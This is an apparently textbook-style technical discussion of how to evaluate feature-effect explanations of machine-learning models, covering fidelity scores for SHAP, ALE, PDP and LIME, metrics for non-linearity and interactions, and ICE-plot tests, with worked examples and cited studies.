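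A model known to be additive can be used to check the procedure itself. Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024), in *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, show that ALE recovers each component of an additive function exactly, apart from a constant. PDPs do too. The rebuilt predictions should then match the model's except for small errors from the grid and the sample, and larger errors suggest a bug. Selbæk and Hammer found a bug of this kind during development. The standard LIME software stores its regression coefficients under one label and a copy with the signs reversed under another, and reading the obvious one reversed the signs in every local model. They now run LIME on a model that increases in one feature and confirm that the coefficient is positive.

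### Scores on 13 real data sets

Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real data sets, with between 270 and 8,192 observations, and nine synthetic designs in which they could set feature dependence and interaction strength separately. On each they trained random forests, gradient boosting, multilayer perceptrons (a basic kind of neural network) and support vector machines, with 20 random splits into training and test data. They left out data sets with mostly two-valued features because a curve over two values is just a straight line, which makes it impossible to distinguish between curve-based methods.

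The table gives the average scores on the real data. The middle column gives the scores after shuffling the heights along each curve, which kept the sizes of the effects the same but no longer matched them to the right feature values. The last column gives the scores after multiplying each curve by a number chosen by least squares to match the model's predictions.

| Explanation | Intact | Heights shuffled | Curves rescaled |
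|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

The scores of all four methods drop sharply when the heights are shuffled, as they should if the score depends on what the explanation contains. The three-feature example shows why the scores fall below zero. Shuffling the line $3x_1$ leaves its variance at 3 but removes its relation to the model, so the mean squared error rises from 12 to $15 + 3 = 18$ on average and the score falls from 0.2 to −0.2. A wrong curve with large effects adds more error than a flat one, which is also why LIME's score falls least. LIME's local regressions include a penalty that shrinks the coefficients, so its curves are too flat to add much error when they are wrong. The shrinkage also lowers LIME's score before shuffling, and rescaling recovers much of that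 loss.

Rescaling also narrows SHAP's lead over PDPs, from 0.096 to 0.018. Much of that lead therefore comes from the heights of the curves rather than their shapes. An analyst who only wants to know whether an effect rises, falls or levels off has less reason to prefer SHAP than the first column suggests. (The gain from rescaling is also a sign of feature dependence.)

The binning could have produced SHAP's lead. To test this, Selbæk and Hammer applied the same binning directly to the model's predictions, without any explanation method, and rescaled the resulting curves. These scored 0.781 on average, below the rescaled curves from SHAP, ALE and PDP, although the difference from ALE could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Selbæk and Hammer write in their introduction that this control scores below every explanation method, but LIME's rescaled curves scored only 0.762. The control therefore supports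 SHAP's result reasonably well but provides little support for LIME's.

SHAP's lead also depends on the data. On all five synthetic designs with independent features, SHAP scored lower than PDP, by 0.005 on average. Theory predicts this because summed PDPs are the best additive summary when features are independent, and SHAP curves estimate the same summary with extra noise. On the real data sets, which have dependent features, SHAP beat PDP on 12 of 13. ALE and PDP scored too close to separate, even though ALE was designed for dependent features. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that dependence helps ALE and interactions hurt it, but they did not test this.

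The PDP average of 0.702 would have been worse with a fourteenth data set, *magic_telescope*. Selbæk and Hammer removed it because the summed PDPs of one model, a support vector machine, did far worse than guessing the average, and that single failure dominated every average that included it. They disclose this and admit that it removes evidence for their argument about dependence. The 0.702 therefore describes PDPs only on data where they did not fail catastrophically. Selbæk and Hammer also used 20 bins throughout, so it is unknown how much the SHAP and LIME scores depend on that setting.

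Scores against the observed outcomes look much more alike. Selbæk and Hammer measured these with the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The original models averaged 0.917, the predictors rebuilt from SHAP 0.895, from PDPs 0.890, from ALE 0.870 and from LIME 0.845. But a linear model fitted to the raw data, without using the models being explained, reached 0.883. A rebuilt predictor can therefore predict outcomes quite accurately without describing the model well.

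A fidelity score compares only the explanation's total with the model's prediction, so even a high score doesn't show that the individual contributions are right. Suppose that two features are exact copies of each other and the model adds them, $f = x_1 + x_2$. An explanation that credits everything to the first, $2x_1$, reproduces every prediction exactly. Detecting this error requires a model whose true contributions are known. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) compares explanations with the true contributions of additive models, feature by feature. SHAP had the smallest errors on all the real data sets, often by several orders of magnitude, while LIME failed to explain a substantial portion of the synthetic models at all.

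### Testing the rival quality metrics

Researchers have proposed many other measures of explanation quality, and Selbæk and Hammer tested five of them. They damaged an explanation by a known amount, either by adding random noise to the curves or by shuffling the heights as described above, and recorded how often each measure gave the original the better score.

The five metrics measure different things:

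- Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with their average values and checks whether the prediction changes in line with the attributions.
- Infidelity adds small random changes to the input and compares the change in the prediction with the change that the attributions imply.
- Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly.
- Complexity and sparseness both measure how far the attributions concentrate on a few features, the first with entropy and the second with the Gini index, a measure of inequality.

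The table shows how often each metric gave the intact explanation the better score, where chance is 0.5. The noise is in units of each curve's standard deviation.

| Metric | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Heights shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Rebuilding the predictions | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
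| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Infidelity handles noise well but usually gives a shuffled explanation a better score than the real one. Selbæk and Hammer say this happens because the metric depends largely on the magnitudes of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. Complexity and sparseness give the damaged explanation a better score in every column. Noise tends to inflate a few features at random, which concentrates the attributions and improves both scores. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, so this is a problem mainly for people who read them as general measures of quality. Toolkits that list them next to faithfulness metrics encourage that reading.

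Max-sensitivity does well here, but I would not rely on it alone, because an explanation that gave the same numbers for every input would get a perfect score no matter how wrong it was.

That score would reflect only that the explanation is constant. Selbæk and Hammer do not claim that their test beats faithfulness correlation either, since the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). They also point out that the damage was done to curves, which their test uses directly, so another kind of damage might produce a different order.

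### Fitting the best possible stand-in

A low score can mean that the explanation is poor or that no explanation of that kind could do better. Maximum Interpretation Decomposition (MID), computed by the *midr* package, helps to distinguish these cases by finding the best-fitting sum of low-order terms. A first-order MID contains only main effects, and a second-order MID adds an interaction for every pair of features. The software typically represents main effects as curves made of straight segments and interactions as surfaces over a grid, and fits their heights to the model's predictions by least squares.

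The package reports the uninterpreted variation ratio,

$$\mathcal{U} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(X) - F_m(X))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))},$$

where $F_m$ is the sum of all fitted terms up to order $m$. This is one minus the $R^2$ of the stand-in. In the three-feature example, the ratio is 0.8 for a first-order MID and practically zero for a second-order one, so the analyst learns that two-feature plots would be enough.

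Comparing this ratio with the score of an existing explanation shows whether the explanation needs different curves or interactions. Suppose a model's summed PDPs score 0.60. If a first-order MID reaches 0.95 on the same test data, one curve per feature is enough, but the PDPs are the wrong curves. If it also reaches only 0.60, the explanation has to include interactions to score higher. The additive share computed from PDPs does not separate these cases when features are dependent, because it is no longer an upper limit. Selbæk and Hammer found that 48 per cent of the scores for methods other than PDP exceeded it on the real data.

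MID fits many parameters, so it can overfit the model's predictions just as a model can overfit data. The package's developers demonstrate this with a neural network trained on 2,000 observations of ten features, five of which affect the outcome. A second-order MID with 10 main effects and 45 interactions left 0.12 per cent of the variation uninterpreted on the training data and 0.53 per cent on new data. Both figures are small, but the figure for new data is more than four times as large, and only that figure measures how well MID reproduces the model's predictions on inputs that were not used to fit it.

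MID handles dependent features better than PDPs do. In a simulation with two nearly identical features, 50 neural networks were trained on data from a known additive function. The PDPs deviated from the true effects because they used predictions far from the data, while the MID and ALE curves stayed close to the true effects. MID's main drawback is computing time. With 16 features and 10,000 observations, a second-order MID has 3,400 parameters. Fitting it took between 18 and 55 seconds with five of the six algorithms tested, and half an hour with the slowest.

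### What a single SHAP value averages away

All the scores so far are averages over many observations, but people often use SHAP to explain a single prediction, where the explanation residual is always zero. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) introduces another quantity to check. A SHAP value is an average of a feature's contributions. In the common version of SHAP, these contributions are all equal if the feature does not interact with the others, so averaging them loses no information.

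At the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) of the three-feature example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have a SHAP value of 1.5. The feature $x_1$ contributes 1.5 whichever other features are known. But $x_2$ contributes 0 if $x_3$ is unknown and 3 if it is known, so its SHAP value matches neither contribution.

To measure the discrepancy, Kumar and colleagues treat every set of known features as a corner of a cube. An edge joins two corners if their sets differ by one feature. For feature $j$, the target for each edge is the feature's contribution if the edge adds $j$, and zero otherwise. They then use least squares to find values at the corners whose differences along the edges best match these targets. The fitted value at the full set minus the fitted value at the empty set is the SHAP value. The Shapley residual is the target minus the fitted difference on each edge.

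For $x_2$, the best fit assigns 0 when neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ is known, 0.75 when only $x_2$ is known, −0.75 when only $x_3$ is known and 1.5 when both are, whether or not $x_1$ is known. The edge that adds $x_2$ to the empty set has a target of 0 and a fitted difference of 0.75, while the edge that adds $x_2$ to $x_3$ has a target of 3 and a fitted difference of 2.25. On every edge that adds $x_2$ or $x_3$, the fitted difference is 0.75 above or below the target. The fit for $x_1$ is exact, so its residual is zero.

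Residuals can also be summed over a set of features. The residuals of $x_2$ and $x_3$ sum to zero on every edge, so these features interact with each other and with no others at this input. To compare residuals across cases, Kumar and colleagues divide the length of the residual vector by that of the contribution vector.

Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. On average it predicted a probability of 0.24, but for one observation, at hour 10 with a light level of 320, it predicted 0.01. For this observation, learning the light level raises the expected prediction by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. The SHAP value of light is the average of these two changes, −0.04, which makes light look nearly irrelevant, although the large residual indicates that it is not.

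The warning means something different for the version of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features. Kumar and colleagues consider the additive model $x_1 + 3x_2$ at the input (1, 1), with correlation $\alpha$ between the features. The SHAP values are $1 + \alpha$ and $3 - \alpha$, and both residuals are $2\alpha$. The model has no interactions, so these residuals come entirely from the data.

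Computing Shapley residuals requires the expected prediction for every possible set of known features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. This limits the method to about 20 or 30 features. Kumar and colleagues also say that nobody has yet tested whether people make better decisions when they see the residuals, which may be as hard to understand as the SHAP values they qualify.

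### How high a score is high enough

No $R^2$ threshold suits every purpose, but the score is easier to judge when converted into a typical error. The root mean squared residual is $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$ times the standard deviation of the model's predictions. An $R^2$ of 0.80 means a typical error of 45 per cent of a standard deviation, 0.95 means 22 per cent, and even 0.99 means 10 per cent.

How much error is acceptable depends on the decision. Suppose a bank's model predicts the probability of default, and the bank refuses applicants above 0.20. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.15, an explanation with a score of 0.95 has a typical error of about 0.034. That is accurate enough to describe which features generally raise the risk. But for an applicant with a prediction of 0.22, the prediction rebuilt from the explanation could easily be 0.19, and the explanation would then give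 reasons for accepting an applicant the bank refused.

A high overall score can also hide a group for which the explanation is badly wrong. If $x_3$ in the three-feature example were negative for only 2 per cent of observations, the PDP of $x_2$ would have a slope of 5.76 and the summed PDPs would score 0.94 overall. They would score above 0.99 for the 98 per cent with a non-negative $x_3$, but −2.07, far worse than guessing the average, for the other 2 per cent, where $x_2$ has the opposite effect.

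This barely affects the overall score because the group is small, yet the group might be patients with a rare condition or applicants from one district. Analysts should therefore look at the largest residuals as well as the average, and compute the score separately for any group they care about. They should also plot the residuals against every feature, including those with flat curves. In this example, a plot against $x_3$ would show residuals within 0.24 of zero where $x_3$ is non-negative and as large as 11.76 where it is negative. A random test set of 200 observations would contain only about four from the small group, but comparing $f$ and $g$ requires no observed outcomes, so the analyst can add any available unlabelled records.

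## Checking for non-linear effects

People often want to summarize a feature's effect as a single number, such as "each extra year of age adds half a point to the predicted risk." This assumes the effect is linear. Fidelity scores don't test that assumption, because the curves they evaluate can have any shape. If the summary is meant to hold for everyone, the analyst has to check how straight the feature's main effect is over its whole range. If it is about one patient, the model only has to be roughly linear over the changes that matter for that patient.

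### A correct curve with a meaningless slope

For a model with one feature, $f = x^2$, where $x$ is uniform on $[-1, 1]$, the PDP and the ALE curve both show the parabola, and predictions rebuilt from either one match the model's exactly. The average slope is zero because the fall on the left cancels the rise on the right. A linear regression fitted to the predictions also gives a coefficient of zero, and a reader who saw only that coefficient would conclude that the model does not use $x$. Curvature therefore invalidates a coefficient or an average slope used in place of the curve, but not a PDP or an ALE plot, which is meant to show the shape of an effect.

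Such averages are common in econometrics and medicine, where analysts call them average marginal effects. In *Marginal effects for non-linear prediction functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) advise against using them to summarise machine-learning models. They trained a support vector machine on 4,898 white wines and found that raising the pH by 0.3 changed the predicted quality by about zero on average. When they split the wines by alcohol content, the average change was +0.12 for the weaker wines and −0.39 for the stronger ones. Here the effects cancel because pH interacts with alcohol content, but a curved effect can also have an average slope near zero, and the average alone can't distinguish the two cases.

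### Counting the straight pieces in a curve

Molnar and colleagues introduced main effect complexity (MEC), a measure of curvature, in the same 2019 paper as IAS. MEC approximates each feature's ALE curve with straight segments and counts the parameters needed to describe them.

The procedure begins by fitting one straight line to the curve. If the line reproduces at least 95 per cent of the curve's variance, one segment is enough. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the range at the point that gives the best fit, with a separate line on each side. It adds further cuts, leaving the earlier ones in place, until it reaches 95 per cent or a maximum number of segments. Finally, it flattens any segment whose slope it can remove without falling below 95 per cent. The score for feature $j$ is

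$$\mathrm{MEC}_j = K + S - 1,$$

where $K$ is the number of segments and $S$ the number that still have a slope. A straight line scores $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, and a V shape scores $2 + 2 - 1 = 3$. The model's overall score weights each feature by the variance $V_j$ of its ALE curve:

$$\mathrm{MEC} = \frac{\sum_j V_j\,\mathrm{MEC}_j}{\sum_j V_j}.$$

The 95 per cent threshold is a matter of judgement. Molnar and colleagues found anything between 90 and 99 per cent visually reasonable, but the choice can change the score. Two segments account for 93.75 per cent of the variance of the parabola above, so it scores 3 with a threshold of 90 per cent. With a threshold of 95 per cent, it needs a third segment, which can be flat, and scores 4.

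The table gives the MEC of the three kinds of model whose IAS appeared earlier.

| Data set | Decision tree | Support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Boston house prices | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Superconductors | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Abalone | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Molnar and colleagues might prefer the support vector machine for abalone, since it is as accurate as the random forest, has fewer interactions, and needs only about one number per feature to describe its main effects. They also fitted an additive boosting model to the Boston data. That model had an interaction strength (IAS) of 0 and a main effect complexity (MEC) of 2.5, so its feature effect curves describe it completely, but the curves are too non-linear to summarize with one coefficient per feature.

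A score of 1 can mean a straight line or a single jump between two flat levels, since the jump scores $2 + 0 - 1 = 1$. scikit-explain's *Feature Interactions* documentation describes only the straight line. On the superconductor data, Molnar and colleagues trained a decision tree of depth two that used three features and had an MEC of 1.0. A tree of that depth has at most three splits, so each feature had exactly one, and each effect was a jump. It would be wrong to say of any feature in that model that the prediction rises by a fixed amount per unit. Analysts should look at the curve even when the score is 1.

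MEC also doesn't measure interactions, so it has to be read together with IAS. In the three-feature example, $x_1$ has a straight curve and the other two curves are flat, with no variance, so the MEC is exactly 1 even though the main effects account for only a fifth of the variance.

When the score is above 1, the analyst can report a slope for each segment instead of a single coefficient. For a V-shaped effect, that means one slope below the turning point and another above it. Requiring a straight line for every feature can reduce accuracy. In the search for wine models, the most accurate model had an average error of 0.41 and an MEC of 4.2, while the best model with an MEC of 1 had an average error of 0.58. Some of that difference arises because the straight-line model also had no interactions.

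### How far a straight line holds from one observation

To explain one prediction, an analyst can simply change the input by a realistic amount and record what happens. This is a forward marginal effect (FME). For an observation $x$, a chosen set of features $S$ and a vector of steps $h$, Scholbeck and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{FME} = f(x_S + h,\, x_{-S}) - f(x).$$

When $S$ contains a single feature, the FME is the difference in height between two points on the observation's individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which plots the observation's prediction against that feature.

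The more common definition of a marginal effect uses the derivative, the slope of the tangent at $x$. People then read it as the effect of a one-unit increase, which is only right if the function is straight over that unit. For $f = x^2$ at $x = 0.5$, the derivative is 1, but increasing $x$ by one unit raises the prediction by 2. Derivatives are useless for tree-based models, whose predictions are constant between jumps, so that the slope is zero almost everywhere. (Gradients inside neural networks carry the same risk when people use them to predict large changes.)

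An FME is exact for its own step, but it does not describe what happens along the way. Suppose that ageing a patient by ten years raises the predicted risk of diabetes by 5 percentage points. A doctor may want to infer that five years would add 2.5. The non-linearity measure (NLM) of Scholbeck and colleagues checks whether that inference is safe. Let $\varphi(t)$ be the prediction after a fraction $t$ of the step, and $\bar\varphi$ its average along the path. Then

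$$\mathrm{NLM} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \big(\varphi(t) - \varphi(0) - t\,\mathrm{FME}\big)^2 dt}{\int_0^1 \big(\varphi(t) - \bar\varphi\big)^2 dt}.$$

The numerator compares the model with the secant, the straight line between the two end points, and the denominator compares the model with a constant, its average prediction. An NLM of 1 means the path is perfectly straight, and an NLM of 0 means the secant does no better than the average prediction. The NLM can be negative because the secant must pass through both end points, so it can fit worse than the average prediction.

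The function $f = \sin(\pi x)$ shows how badly an FME can mislead without this check. For a step from 0 to 1, both end points have a prediction of 0, so the FME is 0. In between, the prediction rises to 1 and falls back. The secant is the constant 0, so the numerator is $\int_0^1 \sin^2(\pi t)\,dt = 0.5$. The average prediction is $2/\pi \approx 0.637$, which makes the denominator $0.5 - 4/\pi^2 \approx 0.095$. The NLM is therefore $1 - 0.5/0.095 \approx -4.28$. Shorter steps from the same starting point give very different results:

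| Step from $x = 0$ | Change implied by the tangent | Actual change (FME) | NLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 3.14 | 0.00 | −4.28 |

Scholbeck and colleagues suggest treating any NLM below 0 as non-linear. Their stricter threshold is 0.9, and they call the set of steps that reach it a linear trust region, though they admit that the threshold is debatable. The lower bound of 0 looks too lenient for most purposes. At a step of 0.5 in the table, the NLM is 0.76, yet half the step already produces 71 per cent of the change. A sudden jump can also score above 0. In the three-feature example, when $x_2 = 0.5$ and $x_3$ moves from −0.5 to 0.5, the prediction jumps by 6 at the midpoint. The NLM is 0.67, although moving $x_3$ only part of the way changes the prediction by either 0 or the full 6. If the jump came a tenth of the way along the path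 instead, the FME would be the same but the NLM would be −1.70.

To test both measures on a known function, Scholbeck and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 1,000 noise-free observations of

$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3 - 0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5,$$

with five more features that have no effect. All ten features were uniform on $[0, 1]$, and every step was 0.1. The true effects of such a step are 1 for $x_4$ and 0.5 for $x_5$; the average FMEs were 0.92 and 0.46. The NLM indicated strong linearity for both features. For $x_3$, it was high near the ends of the range and low around 0.5, where the parabola turns. This is a smooth function and a model that fits it well, so the test is an easy one. In another simulation, they added noise to data whose true relation was straight for negative $x$. The fitted model was slightly curved there, which affected the FMEs and NLM values.

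One very negative NLM can outweigh many good ones in an average. In the test above, Scholbeck and colleagues set negative values to zero before averaging. The denominator approaches zero when the prediction hardly changes along the path, so a deviation too small to matter in practice can produce a very negative NLM. Reporting the size of the largest departure from the secant as well helps to identify these cases.

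The R package *fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023) computes both the forward marginal effect and the non-linearity measure (NLM). It also handles steps in several features at once, whereas a simple plot can show at most two. Löwe and colleagues note that the NLM for such a step covers only changes that keep the features in the same proportion. If a step raises age by ten years and weight by 5 kg, a high NLM supports conclusions about a change of five years and 2.5 kg, but not about ten years with no change in weight.

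### How LIME fits its line

LIME answers a similar question by fitting a line to many artificial inputs. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, set out the procedure. LIME draws inputs $x'$ by sampling every feature separately from its own distribution, and it obtains the model's prediction for each one. It gives each input a weight $\pi_h(x')$, which shrinks with its distance from the explained input at a rate set by the width $h$. It then chooses the linear function $g$ that minimises

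$$\sum_{x'} \pi_h(x')\,\big(f(x') - g(x')\big)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complicated explanations. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

The usual check is the local $R^2$, which measures what share of the weighted variance in the neighbourhood's predictions is reproduced by $g$. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, averages it over all test cases. This average can hide individual cases where the line fits badly.

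Both the coefficients and the local $R^2$ depend on the width. For $\sin(\pi x)$ at $x = 0$, a simplified version of LIME, with equal weights inside a window and no penalty, gives these values:

| Window | Coefficient | Local $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.11 | above 0.999 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 2.43 | 0.99 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | −0.09 | 0.01 |

The narrowest window has a nearly perfect fit but gives the worst estimate of what happens if $x$ rises to 1. Its coefficient implies an increase of 3.11, but the prediction does not change. Almost any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough neighbourhood, so a high local $R^2$ there is weak evidence that the effect is linear. It becomes informative when the neighbourhood is as wide as the changes the user is considering.

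A narrow neighbourhood can also inflate the score through overfitting, because few of the sampled inputs then have much weight. Even with 50 equally weighted points, a linear regression on 20 features explains, on average, about 41 per cent of the variance in pure noise. Analysts should therefore compute the local $R^2$ on fresh inputs from the same neighbourhood, which removes this inflation but leaves the choice of neighbourhood arbitrary. Scholbeck and colleagues call goodness of fit to such an uncertain artificial sample a questionable measure of faithfulness.

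LIME's default width is three quarters of the square root of the number of features, or about 3.4 for 20 features. Distances between observations also grow with the number of features. With 20 independent, standardised features, two random observations typically lie about 6.3 apart. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) therefore overstates the problem somewhat when it argues that a width above 1 cannot count as truly local. A sensible width depends on the distances in the data and can differ between explained inputs. *Green LIME* (2025) points out that tuning the width separately for each input means running LIME many times.

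### What repeated runs and better fits show

Amoukou and Brunel measured how much the width matters on a data set of 1,000 German credit applicants with 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80 per cent of the data and explained its predictions for the rest, first with the median distance between observations as the width and then with half of it. Twenty per cent of the coefficients changed sign. The count includes coefficients close to zero, where a change of sign means little, but either width would have been easy to defend in advance. A loan officer could tell some applicants that a feature helped or hurt them, depending on the width used.

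*Beyond Linear Surrogates* compared LIME with the paper's own method, HF-LIME, and with an existing alternative called LEMON. The comparison covered five data sets, three kinds of model and six widths, including LIME's default. HF-LIME's local error was 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's on average, and LEMON's was 47 per cent lower. Researchers who test their own method tend to choose settings that suit it, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. LEMON's result is more persuasive because the researchers had no reason to favour it, and it suggests that LIME often fits worse than it needs to.

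Random sampling is another source of error. In a test on neural networks in *ExpProof* (2025), raising LIME's sample from 300 to 5,000 inputs improved fidelity on every data set. However, the spread of the fidelity scores shrank clearly only on the German credit data, where fidelity was already highest.

More samples reduce the noise in the coefficients, but they don't remove the error from fitting a linear model to a function with curvature or interactions. In the three-feature example, if LIME samples the full range with equal weights, the best linear fit is $3x_1$, with a coefficient of zero for $x_2$. Increasing the number of samples from 300 to 5,000 reduces the standard deviation of the estimated $x_2$ coefficient between runs from about 0.46 to 0.11, but the local $R^2$ stays near 0.2.

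Researchers often measure stability by the cosine similarity between the coefficients from repeated runs, where 1 means they always point in the same direction. With 5,000 samples, the example would score about 0.998, even though its explanation misses 80 per cent of the variance. Repeated runs can therefore produce similar coefficients even when the linear approximation is poor. The energy study runs LIME ten times per case and wrongly takes a stability close to 1 as a sign that the approximation works well.

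*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found this pattern on benchmark data. Ordinary linear LIME often had a stability close to 1.0, while a more flexible neural decision tree stand-in had higher fidelity on most of the data sets. The paper's explanation is that simple stand-ins are stable because they are less sensitive to small changes in the sample, but that they miss complex decision boundaries. Here too, the method with higher fidelity is the one the paper proposes. Even so, its fidelity stayed below 0.9 on two well-known data sets, Iris and Breast Cancer.

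These high stability scores seem to conflict with LIME's reputation for giving different answers on every run. They are high partly because large coefficients dominate cosine similarity. The coefficient vectors (3, 6, 0.1) and (3, 6, −0.1) have a similarity of 0.9996, although the third effect has changed direction. The number of features also matters. For images, LIME's features are patches that it switches on and off, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) found that how a scanned page was cut into patches affected consistency more than any other setting tested. Standard methods broke text and layout into many irregular fragments, so LIME had more coefficients to estimate from its samples. Patches that followed the document's structure were often fewer and gave more consistent explanations.

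If repeated runs disagree, more samples or fewer features will usually help. If the runs agree but the local $R^2$ on fresh inputs is low, more computation won't help, and the analyst needs a smaller neighbourhood or a non-linear surrogate. A smaller neighbourhood may no longer cover the change the user asked about. In that case it is simpler to drop the linear surrogate and report the forward marginal effect (FME) for that change, with its non-linearity measure (NLM).

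## Detecting interactions between two features

An additive share of 0.2 means that the one-feature curves leave out most of the model, but it does not show which features interact. To identify those features, analysts usually plot the features one at a time and then score the pairs.

### Curves for single observations

An ICE curve plots the prediction for one observation against one feature, while the other features keep that observation's values. For feature $j$ and observation $i$, its height at the value $v$ is

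$$\mathrm{ICE}^{(i)}_j(v) = f\left(v,\, x^{(i)}_{-j}\right).$$

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots to show the differences that a partial dependence plot (PDP) averages out. The ICE curves require no extra computation, because the PDP is their average and the software has to compute all of them to draw it.

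If feature $j$ interacts with nothing, the model has the form $f(x) = g(x_j) + h(x_{-j})$. The curve for observation $i$ is then $g(v)$ plus a constant, so all the curves are parallel and differ only in height. Conversely, if all the curves are parallel, moving $x_j$ from a reference value $v_0$ to $v$ changes every prediction by the same amount $d(v)$. The prediction is therefore $d(x_j) + f(v_0, x_{-j})$, which is a function of $x_j$ plus a function of the other features. Parallel curves rule out interactions of any order that involve $x_j$, at least for the observations in the plot.

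In the three-feature example, about half of the curves of $x_2$ rise with slope 6 and the rest fall with slope −6, so they average to the flat PDP. The curves of $x_1$ are parallel, with slope 3. Each curve of $x_3$ is flat except for a jump of $12x_2$ at zero, so the jumps range from −12 to 12.

Curves from real models often start at different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. A centred ICE plot subtracts from each curve its height at a reference value, usually the smallest or largest value in the data. With −1 as the reference, the curves of $x_2$ collapse onto two lines that end at 12 and −12, and those of $x_1$ collapse onto one. Goldstein and colleagues used this plot on a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. The PDP for home age was nearly flat, but the centred curves spread apart by up to 14 per cent of the price range.

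A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each ICE curve, with the standard deviation of the slopes underneath. Without interactions, all the slopes coincide and the standard deviation is zero. For $x_2$, the plot has two horizontal lines, at 6 and −6, and a standard deviation of 6 throughout. The plot can also show where in a feature's range an interaction occurs. In the Boston model, the slopes were close to zero below an age value of about 60, and above it some were positive and others negative. For tree-based models, the curves need smoothing before their slopes are calculated.

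Dandl, Biecek and colleagues, in *Model Interpretation*, recommend always drawing the PDP and ICE curves together. In their example, a boosting model of credit risk, the ICE curves for loan amount look roughly parallel, so they conclude that loan amount has no strong interactions. But the curves were uncentred, and a wide spread of heights can hide moderate differences in shape.

### Picking the real plot out of a lineup

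The ICE curves of a flexible model are almost never exactly parallel, and some of the differences may come from noise in the training data. Goldstein and colleagues devised a visual test for this, modelled on a police lineup:

1. Fit a model of the form $g(x_j) + h(x_{-j})$ to the data. The other features may interact among themselves, but $x_j$ acts alone.
2. Create artificial outcomes by adding noise to this model's predictions. The noise consists of the model's own residuals, either resampled or with randomly flipped signs.
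3. Train the original type of model on the artificial outcomes and draw its ICE plot.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there are 19 such plots, insert the real plot at random, and ask someone which of the 20 looks different.

If $x_j$ does not interact with another feature, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice is evidence of an interaction at the 5 per cent level. The test is valid only if the viewer has not already seen the real plot.

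Goldstein and colleagues first applied the test to a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The model predicted each patient's score on a depression scale after 15 weeks. The PDP for the treatment was flat, suggesting that the choice of treatment makes no difference. But for individual patients, switching treatment changed the predicted score by up to 3 points in either direction, which Goldstein and colleagues consider highly significant clinically. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones. The real plot was clearly identifiable in the lineup.

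They then tested the effect of pH in a neural network that predicts the quality of white wines. The real plot was easy to confuse with one of the artificial ones, and they call the evidence modest. In the neural network, a higher pH goes with better predicted quality for strong wines and worse for weak ones. Raising the pH had the opposite effects in a support vector machine that Scholbeck and colleagues trained on white-wine data, which is another reason for doubt. The two interactions can hardly both hold for wine itself, even though each is present in its model.

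Someone who has to explain a particular model's predictions still needs to report such an interaction, even if noise produced it. The lineup matters when the aim is to learn about patients or wines.

### Finding the partner

The curves of $x_2$ show that it interacts with another feature, but not which one. One way to find out is to colour each curve by the value of a candidate feature. Colouring by $x_3$ separates the rising curves from the falling ones, while colouring by $x_1$ leaves them mixed. Goldstein and colleagues did this with the Boston model and found that predicted prices rose with age in neighbourhoods where homes had more rooms than the median, and fell in the others.

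A two-dimensional PDP varies two features together and averages over the rest:

$$\mathrm{PD}_{jk}(v,w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(v,\, w,\, x^{(i)}_{-jk}\right).$$

The result is a surface, usually drawn as a heat map. If the two features do not interact, all slices through the surface in the same direction are parallel. For $x_2$ and $x_3$, the slices along $x_2$ fall on one side of $x_3 = 0$ and rise on the other. For $x_1$ and $x_2$, the surface is a tilted plane.

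In a two-feature plot, large main effects can dominate the colours and hide an interaction. In *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) suggest subtracting the two one-feature curves and plotting only the remainder.

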